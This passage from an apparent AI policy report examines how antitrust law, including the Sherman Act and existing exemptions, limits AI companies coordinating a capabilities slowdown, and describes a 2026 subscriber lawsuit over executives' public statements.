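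Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. This would be worth doing even if no agreement is in sight, because governments cannot build and test such tools during a crisis.

### Whether companies may coordinate

Antitrust law limits what companies can do together while governments negotiate. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, SpaceX, supported him the same day. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press.

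The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Subscribers who sued would still have to prove that an agreement existed, because rivals can say similar things in public without making one. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition.

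The companies disagree about how much antitrust law restricts them. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, companies that register a joint research project face ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose a case. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

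Caution about a broad antitrust exemption is reasonable. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. A broad exemption might also protect agreements on prices or release dates that are unrelated to safety.

For testing and reporting, most of the antitrust problem disappears if governments require them. A developer that gives an institute 30 days of access because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals. Warnings between companies need more care, but regulators could list what companies may share, such as a method of bypassing safeguards or the signs of an intrusion, and exclude prices and product plans. A private agreement among developers to slow down would remain risky even with the White House's approval, because customers could still sue if the government decided not to prosecute.
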